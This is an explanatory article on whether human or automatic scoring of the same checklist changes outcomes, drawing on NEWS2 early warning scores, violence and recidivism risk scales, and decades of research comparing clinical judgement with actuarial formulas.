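# Human and automatic scoring of the same checklist: does it matter who computes the score?

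## What changes when a machine scores the same checklist?

A structured instrument is a fixed list of items with written rules for answering them and, usually, for turning the answers into a score. Hospitals use such instruments to notice patients who are getting worse, and courts and prisons use them to estimate how likely someone is to be violent. Cockpit checklists and the grids of criteria teachers use to mark essays are structured instruments too. For a long time people applied all of these by hand. In many places software now does some or all of the work, using the same items and rules. The score may well be the same, but the people who used to produce it may look, check and decide differently once a machine produces it for them.

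The second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) is a convenient first example because its scoring rules fit on a single page. The Royal College of Physicians based it on six signs that British ward staff measure anyway (*National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*, 2017). Each sign earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the healthy range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. Suppose a nurse records the readings below for an adult on a ward. The points come from the College's scoring table, *Chart 1* (2017).

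| Sign | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A score of seven is the threshold for an emergency response. Under the College's response table, *Chart 4* (2017), the nurse must immediately tell the medical team, at specialist registrar level or above. A team with critical care skills then assesses the patient, staff monitor the vital signs continuously, and the team considers a move to a high-dependency or intensive care unit.

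Now suppose the nurse mistakenly puts the pulse in the 91 to 110 band, one band too low, when it is only two beats a minute above that range. The pulse then earns 1 point and the total is 6. The patient gets a lesser response, with an urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness and a fresh set of observations at least every hour.

### Five steps from patient to response

There are five steps between this patient and the emergency team. First, someone collects the data by counting breaths and taking blood pressure. Second, someone rates the items, which here means finding the band for each reading. An item rating is the answer to one item, such as the 2 for the pulse. Third, someone combines the ratings under a combination rule, which here is addition. Fourth, the total puts the patient in a category, which is high risk from 7 upwards. Fifth, people decide whether to act on the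 category. The nurse with the misread pulse made the mistake in the rating step, and the addition that followed was correct.

Most NEWS2 ratings are simple look-ups, but a couple require judgement. A newly confused patient scores 3 for consciousness, so someone has to decide whether the confusion is new (when in doubt, staff assume that it is). Oxygen saturation has two scales, and the second is for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide and whose doctors therefore aim for a saturation of only 88–92%. On that scale, 94% on room air scores 0 instead of 1, so the total for the patient in the table drops from 7 to 6 without anyone having made a mistake. The Royal College of Physicians requires a competent clinical decision-maker to choose the scale and record the choice in the notes.

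Acting on a score is also a separate step. The Royal College of Physicians says that clinical concern about a patient should always override a low score, and that staff who decide not to act on a score should write down why. Some hospitals also let senior ward nurses stand down a high alert, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place, as *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2 in an acute respiratory unit* describes.

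"Automatic scoring" can mean that a machine does one of these five steps or all of them. At a minimum, it applies the combination rule; it may also collect the data and rate the items. NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the English health service, looked at five commercial systems for NEWS2 in *National Early Warning Score systems that alert to deteriorating adult patients in hospital* (2020). Four can take readings automatically or accept typed entries. With the fifth, SEND, a nurse types in every value at the bedside. All five systems then calculate the total and send alerts.

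Research often mixes these arrangements. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gathered 20 studies that compared care with and without the score. In one Korean hospital, the electronic record calculated the score. In an American emergency department, a total of 5 triggered a text to the pagers of the charge nurse and the physician. Elsewhere, the intervention was mainly teaching nurses to use the score. To learn what the machine contributed, a reader has to check which steps it performed in each study.

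### Where a difference can come from

Once the seven ratings and the rule for combining them are fixed, any scorer who makes no errors will get the same total. Write the ratings as r₁ to r₇ and the rule as f, so that the total is T = f(r₁, …, r₇). For NEWS2, f is addition, so ratings of 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 give T = 7 whether a nurse or a tablet adds them up. Combining ratings by a fixed rule is called mechanical combination. The alternative is clinical judgement, in which a professional weighs the information in the head. Psychologists have argued since Paul Meehl's work of 1954 about which of the two forecasts better, but that argument is about whether to use a rule at all.

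Human and automatic scoring of the same instrument can therefore differ only if a person or program makes an error, if the ratings are produced differently, or if doing the scoring, or being relieved of it, changes what people notice and do.

People make errors with early warning scores often enough that hospitals buy software to prevent them, but the software has errors too. NICE reports that in April 2015 the British medicines and devices regulator issued a safety notice about two versions of a system called Vitalpac that had given patients scores that were too low. The manufacturer supplied a fix, and hospitals had to review the case notes of patients who might be at risk.

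Vitalpac was also used in a randomised trial that changed little besides who or what calculated the score. Wong, Knight and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay*, divided two trauma wards in Oxford into 12 zones and switched them one at a time, in random order, from paper charts to a hand-held device. Nurses calculated the score themselves on paper, while the device's software calculated it from the vital signs they entered. A score of 3 or more on the local scale they used means urgent attention. At least one score that high appeared in 278 of 628 patient episodes on paper (44%) and in 342 of 604 on the device (57%).

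The patients in the two groups were similar, and nurses took observations about equally often, roughly every seven hours, so it is unlikely that the device group just had more chances to score high. Wong and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that nurses working on paper tend to score too low, especially when a patient first becomes unstable. On that explanation, the device changed the scores by removing errors. Yet the time from a first high score to the next set of observations was no shorter with the device, and the length of stay was about the same (a median of 5.4 days on paper and 5.6 on the device). The comparison is imperfect because the device also displayed advice on what to do next, and about a fifth of the patients in its group had a substantial share of their observations recorded on paper.

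A larger study, *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol Adherence* (Wong, Bonnici and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It followed 12,802 admissions in four hospitals as wards moved from paper to SEND. The score and the rules for responding were identical on paper and on the tablet, but both differed from those of NEWS2. Here, the readings of the patient in the table give 6 points, 3 of them for temperature alone, and a score of 3 is enough to call a senior doctor. After a first score of 3 or more, hospital rules required new observations within the hour. The median wait was 128 minutes on paper and 131 minutes on the tablet. The wards did not switch in a randomised order, and the paper group was much smaller. Still, both groups took about twice the permitted time and differed by only three minutes, which suggests that the delay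 came from acting on the score and that better arithmetic could not shorten it.

Applying a scoring rule without error also preserves any flaws in the rule. NEWS2 records extra oxygen only as a yes or a no, so a patient with COVID-19 can need more and more of it while the total barely changes. For this reason, the Royal College of Physicians' web page *The National Early Warning Score* includes advice to call a senior decision-maker whenever the oxygen requirement rises. A nurse and a machine that both scored such a patient correctly would report the same reassuring total, but the nurse may have just turned up the oxygen and could notice the increase that the score doesn't capture.

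### Four kinds of instrument

How far the logic of the fixed rule carries over to other instruments depends on how much their designers settled in advance. Skeem and Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011), sort tools for predicting violence in this way. They divide the assessment into choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them and producing a final estimate, and ask which of these parts a written rule governs. (Who carries out each part is a separate matter, since a person can follow a fixed rule too.)

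In an actuarial scale, rules govern nearly everything. The designers choose items for their statistical link to the outcome, set the points beforehand and attach a level of risk to each total. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide consider the assessment finished once the scale has assigned the person a level of risk, and they want the scale to replace existing practice. The developers of the Level of Service Inventory, which many prison and probation services use, advise a professional to review the result, because a rare but important fact about someone will never have its own item. Skeem and Monahan add that little was known about how often clinicians then changed the estimate, or why. NEWS2 resembles the Level of Service Inventory, but its working party adjusted the points partly on clinical opinion, whereas a strictly actuarial scale would take them from data.

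Guided professional judgement (called structured professional judgement in the literature) leaves the assessor to combine the ratings and judge the overall risk. The best-known example, the HCR-20, has twenty risk factors, which an assessor rates 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. The assessor then decides whether the person's risk is low, medium or high. The manual gives no formula for combining the ratings, and its writers thought that a single factor could justify a judgement of high risk. A machine therefore has no combination rule to apply, and software that adds up the twenty ratings is scoring a different instrument, even if the form looks the same. Skeem and Monahan point out that most studies comparing the HCR-20 with other tools also used the total, not the judgement the instrument was designed to support.

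The items on a checklist of actions are things to do, such as setting the flaps before take-off, and each has either been done or not. There is usually no total to get wrong. A machine can take over asking whether each action has been done, or checking that a reported action really happened. NEWS2 ends with a list of this kind, since a total of 7 triggers tasks (inform, assess, monitor, consider a transfer) that staff may or may not complete.

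Grading rubrics are at the opposite extreme from the actuarial scale. For each criterion, such as how well an argument is supported, a rubric describes several levels of quality, and the marker picks the description that best fits the work. Adding the marks is trivial, and almost all the difficulty is in the rating. A teacher and a program that use the same rubric may share little beyond its wording, because each has to interpret the descriptions.

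### Agreement and accuracy

Nearly all research on scoring uses two measures that are easy to confuse. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree when they score the same cases. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to.

Study selection in the review by Scott and colleagues is a simple example of reliability. Two reviewers independently read 83 papers and at first agreed on whether to include a paper in 92% of cases. The review kept 32 of the 83, and two people who each kept that share at random would agree about 53% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, gives the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible: (0.92 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.83. Reliability tends to be lower for items that call for judgement. For the German version of the HCR-20, *Risk factors for violence among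 female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* reports a median reliability of 0.65, with values from 0.41 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also reports a measure of validity, a correlation of 0.36 between the instrument's results and later violent offending.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two wards running the same faulty scoring program would presumably agree on every patient and make the same errors. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) reports a pilot study with a similar problem. Three criminologists and three general-purpose language models, in their 2024 versions, judged ten cases using the HCR-20 framework, though the models did not have the manual. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did. They also rated the offenders as more dangerous, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale against the experts' 2.8.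 Farber had invented the cases to protect privacy, so neither group's ratings could be checked against later behaviour.

The Royal College of Physicians reproduces figures for 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 30 days, 5.5% of those whose first NEWS2 score was 0 to 4 had died, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or above. Deaths rise with the score, which is what predictive validity means. But the difference between the 5–6 and 7–8 bands is small, and the misread pulse moves the patient in the table from the higher band to the lower. If that patient has sepsis, the error barely changes the predicted risk of death, yet it replaces an emergency team with an urgent review. A study that measured only how well scores predict death could easily miss one-point errors like this at a threshold.

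A good forecast does not help patients by itself. Many studies have confirmed that NEWS and NEWS2 predict deterioration, at least in the short term. Scott and colleagues reviewed 20 studies to find out whether using the scores saves lives. In the eleven they could pool, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score, but they rated the certainty of that result as low. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, so other changes over the same period could account for part of the difference.

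## What does research on clinical and actuarial prediction say about who should compute?

For almost a century, researchers have compared forecasts that experts make in their heads with forecasts from a fixed formula, and the formula has usually done at least as well. The first of these studies are older than the electronic computer, and in one of the best known a clerk did the calculation, so the results are not evidence that a machine should do the scoring.

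### From a parole tally to Meehl's book

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people released on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the offence, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of these two ways of forecasting behaviour when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

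Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the results as the psychologist Paul Meehl later reported them. The tally's forecasts of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two psychiatrists. Its forecasts of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with only 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' figures probably come from the easier cases, because they could call a case doubtful and make no forecast, while the tally made a forecast for everyone.

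Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared two ways of forecasting the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude test score into an equation based on earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus questionnaires on interests and personality, further test scores and an eight-page form, and they also interviewed the students. For women, the forecasts correlated with actual grades at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, while Grove and Meehl later called the difference for men significant. The earlier reading seems safer because the sample included only 73 men. Either way, the extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

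Meehl's 1954 book gathered between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more so. The exception rested on a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. Meehl was cautious about what this proved, because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and many reports included little information about the clinicians' skill. Some results were also very close. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office and a formula each forecast the grades of 100 new students. All four sets of forecasts had correlations with the actual grades in the 0.60s, and the formula's was the second highest.

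### The count from 136 studies

William Grove and colleagues later made the comparison on a much larger scale in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, published in full in 2000. They looked for English-language studies since the 1920s of forecasts about human behaviour or health, including diagnoses. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical forecast for the same people. The formula could use only information that the clinician also had, and in most of the studies the clinician had more.

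The search produced 136 studies with 617 comparisons between them. To stop a study with many comparisons from dominating the count, Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study. They then converted the different measures of accuracy to a common scale and treated any difference smaller than 0.1 as a tie. For hit rates, the conversion takes the arcsine of the square root, so a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time differ by

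arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.10

A formula therefore counted as more accurate only if it got about ten more cases right in every hundred than the clinician did. For correlations, the same threshold is the difference between 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and the two tied in 64.

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies where they did had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. More experience or training made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. Although the overall count favours the formula, a professional's judgement was roughly as good or better in more than half of the studies.

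Later meta-analyses also favored statistical methods. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners' judgment. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues examined hiring and university admissions and found that combining the same kinds of information by formula, rather than through experts' overall impressions, improved forecasts of job performance by more than half.

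### Collecting information and combining it

A psychologist who interviews an applicant does at least two jobs: gathering information and turning it into a forecast. In 1966 Jack Sawyer pointed out that many comparisons of clinical and actuarial prediction had confused these jobs, and he sorted the studies by how people collected the data and, separately, by how they combined the data.

| Source of the data | Combined in the head | Combined by a rule |
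|---|---|---|
| A professional's interview or observation | The interviewer forms an overall impression | A formula combines the interviewer's ratings |
| Tests and records | A psychologist interprets the scores | A formula combines the scores |
| Both | A psychologist weighs everything together | A formula combines ratings and scores |
| Any of these, plus a forecast made by the other method | A psychologist sees the formula's forecast and may revise it | A formula treats the psychologist's forecast as one more item |

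Whatever the source of the data, Sawyer found that the right-hand column did as well as the left or better. Forecasts tended to be best when a rule combined both kinds of data, so professionals were useful as observers even where their own overall forecasts were not. (Giving them the formula's forecast to revise, in the few settings that researchers have tried, produced worse forecasts than the formula alone.)

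In an early study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale predicted recovery better than psychiatrists did, even though much of its input was clinical opinion and only the adding up was mechanical. Wittman built the scale in 1941 from 30 items. Some were nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Hospital psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. Grove and Meehl reprint the hit rates for five levels of recovery, which work out at about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists across all 343 patients. The psychiatric staff also judged how well each patient had recovered, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate.

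In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated nine features they thought important, and then gave an overall rating of severity. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own feature ratings had a modest one. The feature ratings contained useful information that the pathologists lost when they combined the features themselves.

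The line between judging items and combining them is not always this clear. Dawes and colleagues concede that it is often uncertain whether an overall impression of a patient is an item to feed into a formula or already combines several pieces of information. This matters for the HCR-20, a guide to violence risk with twenty judged items, because an assessor who decides that someone "definitely" lacks insight has already weighed many observations. No rule for adding up the twenty ratings can make that decision more consistent.

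### Why consistency helps

A formula can be more accurate than an expert even when it is built only from that expert's own judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed this with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients had psychosis or neurosis, using the patients' profiles on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 questionnaire scales that best reproduced that psychologist's judgements. He did not use the correct diagnoses in this calculation, so each formula was a model of the psychologist's judgement, including its mistakes.

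Goldberg then compared the judges and their models with the hospital diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model was more accurate than the psychologist. Most of the gains were small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the judges. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

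The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same profile differently on two days, for reasons unrelated to the patient. A formula built from many judgements averages out this variation, but it also loses any insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scales matter only in combination. The formula is therefore more accurate than the psychologist if removing the inconsistency improves accuracy more than losing the insight reduces it.

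Goldberg used an equation that measures both effects. Let R be the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scales, and G the correlation between that sum and the judge's model. Let S be the correlation between the judge's actual judgements and the model, and C the correlation between what is left over in the judgements and what is left over in the diagnoses. Then:

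accuracy of the model = G × R

accuracy of the judge = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, R was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by S reduces this to 0.24, because the psychologists did not always follow their own usual weights. The last term adds about 0.05 for insight that the weighted sum missed, which is less than the psychologists lost through inconsistency.

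If every psychologist gives too much weight to the same misleading scale, models of their judgements will too, and applying the weights consistently won't correct the error. Averaging several people's judgements can also reduce random variation, without a formula for weighting the scales. Goldberg averaged the judgements of all 29 psychologists for each patient and got a correlation of 0.35, higher than that of the average judge or the average model. A model of the averaged judgements did no better (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. However, this approach requires 29 people to read every profile.

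Robyn Dawes took the argument further by showing that the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two predictors are on the same scale and correlate at 0.5. One formula adds them equally, and another counts the first one double. The totals from the two formulas correlate at

(3 + 3 × 0.5) / √((2 + 2 × 0.5) × (5 + 4 × 0.5)) = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98

and so put people in almost the same order. This is why a simple tally like Burgess's can work. Weights still make some difference, however, and in Grove's meta-analysis formulas with fitted weights did better than plain sums.

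Dawes also tried simple rules on the University of Oregon's own graduate admissions in psychology. Grades alone predicted students' later success better than the admissions committee did, although the committee had much more information. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The following year, Dawes told colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included some from below it who seemed to have other strengths. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of those applicants high enough to have a chance of admission.

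The formulas can still be poor at forecasting. Dawes and colleagues describe a follow-up of Pennsylvania prisoners who had parole interviews in 1977 and 1978. The interviewers' ratings correlated at most 0.06 with whether someone failed on parole within a year. A formula using the offence, the number of convictions and breaches of prison rules correlated only 0.22 with it. Much of what happens after release depends on events that nobody can know beforehand, such as which old friends someone runs into.

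### Objections from the clinicians' side

Robert Holt, a psychologist who spent decades arguing with Meehl, thought that many of the comparisons were unfair. Researchers often asked clinicians to forecast outcomes they had never studied, such as college grades, while the formula came from data on exactly that outcome. Holt thought a fair comparison would use clinicians who had studied the outcome and gathered information systematically. He also pointed out that people use judgement in making a formula, when they decide what to forecast and which facts might matter. Dawes and colleagues likewise want experts to suggest new variables. But people make these judgements before they apply the formula to anyone, so the need for them is no reason to use judgement again to combine the items for each person.

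A more serious problem is that a person may have information the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which a critical care doctor, who had examined the patients and taken their histories, forecast their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness. They reply that this is not a fair test of how well each method combines information, because a formula with the same information might have done better, and they note that a later version of the score did outperform doctors. They are right about method, but a hospital has to choose between whole arrangements, including the information each one uses. If the doctor learns things at the bedside that the score leaves out, the doctor's advantage is real until someone adds them to the score. Meehl also accepted that a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg, can justify overriding a formula's forecast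 about what someone will do.

The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis mostly to thresholds, so these differences may have little to do with skill. A doctor who sends patients for tests on slight suspicion will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than a strict rule. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital can change a rule's threshold without changing how the rule combines the evidence.

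The strongest evidence for leaving the last step to a person comes from guided professional judgement, the approach behind the HCR-20. In 2020, Lee Vargen, Karla Jackson and Stephen Hart tested one such guide, the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol, which has 22 risk factors. Research assistants read the files of 100 men who had completed treatment for sexual offending and scored them with the guide and with two actuarial scales. The overall judgements made with the guide predicted new sexual violence over the next ten years about as well as the scales did. Palo Alto University's summary is headlined *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms*, but the results it describes show about equal accuracy. It also cites a 2015 review by Guy, Douglas and Hart that found equal accuracy across many studies.

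Supporters of formulas can fairly reply that simply adding up the guide's ratings worked about as well as the assistants' overall judgement, so the final judgement may have added little to the fixed list. Vargen and colleagues answer that a pattern that holds on average can fail for one person, since someone with few risk factors may still be very dangerous. They add that the guide is also meant for planning treatment and supervision. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the judgement improved the forecasts. The sample was also small, and Hart led the development of the guide. The raters were research assistants working from files, so the study does not show what experienced clinicians would add after meeting the men.

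### A clerk with a table

None of these comparisons tests a person against a machine applying the same rule. Grove and colleagues called a forecast mechanical if anyone could reproduce it exactly, so a printed table and a computer program belong to the same category. The forecasts of Sarbin's clerk count as mechanical, and so does the result when someone adds and subtracts by hand the five MMPI scales in a formula that Goldberg tested. That result correlated with the diagnoses at 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. In the 1970s the Oregon psychologists gave prospective applicants their admissions formula (the average test score plus 100 times the grade average) so that applicants could work out their own chances at home.

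Cost does not settle who should compute the score either. Grove and Meehl argue that when the two methods are equally accurate, the formula should be preferred because it is cheaper, but in their main example a clerk again applies the formula. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision through a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl also quote about $30 for a computer-written interpretation of one MMPI profile, which was more than a clinician cost, since a clinician earning $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes. Those are prices from the 1990s, and software that adds up a score now costs almost nothing per case. The saving is also smaller for an instrument like the HCR-20, since someone still has to make the twenty ratings first.

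Goldberg's results do, however, indirectly support using a machine. Much of a formula's advantage comes from giving the same answer every time, which it does only if it is applied correctly. If random slips reduced the correlation between the recorded totals and the correct ones to 0.9, the accuracy of the five-scale formula would fall from 0.44 to 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.40, and it would lose nearly all its lead over the best psychologist. Sarbin's clerk had only two numbers per student and presumably few distractions, while the Oxford nurses who seem to have scored too low on paper also had a ward full of patients to look after. How much a machine could improve accuracy depends on how often people in the nurses' position get the score wrong.

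## How often do trained people get the score wrong?

People make mistakes with early warning scores even in a classroom, with no patients to look after. In *Calculating early warning scores* (Prytherch, Smith and colleagues, 2006), participants scored sets of vital signs on paper and with Vitalpac on a hand-held computer. They made an error or omission in 24 of 84 scores on paper (29%) and 8 of 84 on the device (10%). Only about half of these mistakes, 12 on paper and 4 on the device, would have led to the wrong action for a patient. Scoring a set also took longer on paper, at 68 seconds compared with 43.

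*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Acute Care* (Mohammed, Hayton and colleagues, 2009) reported an even higher error rate on paper. Each of 26 nurses scored ten written cases, and only 58% of the scores were right. With a hand-held computer, the nurses got 96% right. They did the paper round first, so practice may explain a little of the 38-percentage-point improvement. Four weeks after their wards had started using the device, the nurses repeated the exercise at work instead of in a classroom, and accuracy fell to 88%. The device calculated the scores, so the remaining errors presumably came from what the nurses typed in. They were also working faster by then (24 seconds per score, down from 35), which may have reduced their accuracy.

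### Wrong points and wrong sums

Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan (2010) give the best breakdown of the errors for real patients in *Modified Early Warning Scores*. Nurses had recorded 9,672 totals for 315 adults on four wards. A computer recalculated each total from the vital signs in the notes, and 3,504 of the nurses' totals (36%) did not match.

In 70% of the wrong totals, the nurse gave at least one vital sign the wrong points but added the points correctly. In 20%, the points were right but the sum was wrong, and in 10% both were wrong. A machine that only added the nurses' points would therefore have left about 2,800 totals wrong, or 29% of all totals instead of 36%. To do much better, it would also have to look up the points from the readings.

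Of the nurses' wrong totals, 86% were too low, about six times as many as were too high. This may be partly because a nurse who overlooks an abnormal reading or skips an item adds no points for it. On paper, then, a patient who needs a doctor is more likely to be missed than a stable patient is to get an unnecessary visit.

### What random errors do to a forecast

Errors also weaken the link between scores and outcomes across a whole group. Psychologists call this attenuation, and its size is easy to work out if the errors are random. Suppose the recorded score X is the correct score T plus an error E, and E has nothing to do with either T or the outcome Y. The error makes the recorded scores more spread out without telling anyone more about the outcome, so

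correlation of X with Y = correlation of T with Y × (standard deviation of T / standard deviation of X)

Reliability, in this model, is the share of the variance in recorded scores that comes from real differences between people, which is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. The last term above is its square root. Hence

observed validity = true validity × √reliability

If the correct scores correlate with the outcome at 0.40 and reliability is 0.81, the recorded scores will correlate with it at 0.40 × 0.9, or 0.36.

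The formula does not cover errors that are all in the same direction. If every nurse recorded every total one point too low, the correlation with later deaths would not change, but patients at the threshold would miss the emergency response.

### The Minnesota comparison

Minnesota's prisons provide the most direct test of how much a risk scale loses when people score it by hand. From 2013, caseworkers there filled in the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR), which estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. In *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Duwe and Rocque (2017) compared the caseworkers' scores for people released in 2014 with automated scores.

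The human and automated scores agreed closely, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) from 0.81 to 0.94. Researchers commonly call 0.75 or higher excellent. But the automated scores predicted reoffending significantly better.

*Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a policy brief from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains how Duwe and Rocque traced the loss in accuracy to disagreement. They divided the men into five groups by how closely the caseworkers and the computer agreed, and found that accuracy fell as agreement fell. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Where agreement was between 0.60 and 0.74, the AUC was 0.05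 lower for the caseworkers' scores than for the computer's.

When Duwe first validated the scale in *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool*, its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.81, so a loss of 0.05 is about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Around 8,000 people leave Minnesota's prisons each year, and Duwe and Rocque estimated that a loss of this size would put more than 1,000 of them in the wrong category. Replacing the best machine-learning formula with a simple tally like the one Burgess used in 1928 would cause about as many extra errors. However, Duwe and Rocque's estimate assumes agreement of 0.60 to 0.74, and Minnesota's caseworkers did better than that overall, so the state's own losses from hand scoring were presumably smaller.

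The attenuation formula helps to explain why even "excellent" agreement was not good enough. However, it assumes that the reliability figure comes from two scorers who are equally prone to error, and Duwe and Rocque compared caseworkers with a computer. If the computer made no errors, all the disagreement came from the caseworkers, and agreement of 0.81 means that their scores correlated with the correct ones at only about 0.83. A true correlation of 0.40 would then fall to roughly 0.33, instead of the 0.36 that the formula gives. Duwe and Rocque propose stricter labels for hand-scored risk scales, with agreement excellent only from 0.95 and poor below 0.75. Few researchers would have noticed the problem, since fewer than 4% of the studies in one review of risk scales had looked at agreement between raters.

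Measuring agreement would not have caught every error either. In *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy*, Labrecque, Campbell and colleagues studied trained raters scoring a later version of the Level of Service Inventory. The raters' agreement was adequate to strong, but their accuracy varied widely from item to item.

In the 2017 study, Minnesota's computer apparently used the same items and weights as the caseworkers, since Duwe and Rocque describe both sets of scores as MnSTARR scores. But MnSTARR 2.0, which Minnesota introduced in November 2016, is a different instrument. According to Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025), version 2.0 added 50 items and used a more sophisticated method to choose and weight them. Its later performance therefore does not isolate the effect of changing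 the scorer.

The financial case for automation is also based on version 2.0. Duwe and Rocque estimated that each dollar Minnesota spent on automation would return at least $4.35 within a year and as much as $21.74 after five years. The total return would be $2.8 million, which implies a cost of about $130,000. These figures are forecasts of the value of staff time saved and exclude any benefit from better predictions. Duwe developed the scale and was the department's research director. He and Rocque describe their findings as "somewhat preliminary".

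How far the result applies elsewhere depends on the items. Land (2017), in *Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment*, notes that Duwe and Rocque credit the close agreement to MnSTARR's items, most of which are matters of fact. For the Level of Service Inventory, another study found agreement of only 0.65. Duwe and Rocque suggest replacing questions that call for judgement, so that a scale would record whether a prisoner had any visits instead of asking whether the prisoner is a "social isolate". A computer can look that up, but it is a different question, since some prisoners have close families who live too far away to visit. (Whether a machine could rate the original question is a separate matter.)

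### When the computer knows less

In New South Wales, the computer did worse. Psychologists there use the Static-99R, a ten-item scale covering a man's age, relationships and criminal history, to estimate the risk that he will commit another sexual offence. Scoring it takes a long review of old documents, and several items have complicated rules. Bell and Howard (2020), in *Automated assessment of sexual recidivism risk for custody-based sex offenders*, tried to score it from the prison service's database, which held enough information for only six of the ten items.

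The comparison covered four ways of scoring men who already had a psychologist's assessment. The figures are AUCs for predicting a new conviction for a sexual offence.

| Scoring method | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist, all ten items | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Psychologist, six items | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Computer, the same six items | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Computer, six items with new weights | 0.77 | 0.72 |

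The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because the items and the addition are the same and only the source of the ratings differs. The computer's AUC was 0.04 lower over both periods. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and only 47 of the 1,585 men in the two-year comparison reoffended, so chance could easily account for the gap. The new weights seem to close most of the gap, but Bell and Howard fitted them to men in the same sample, which probably makes that row look better than it should.

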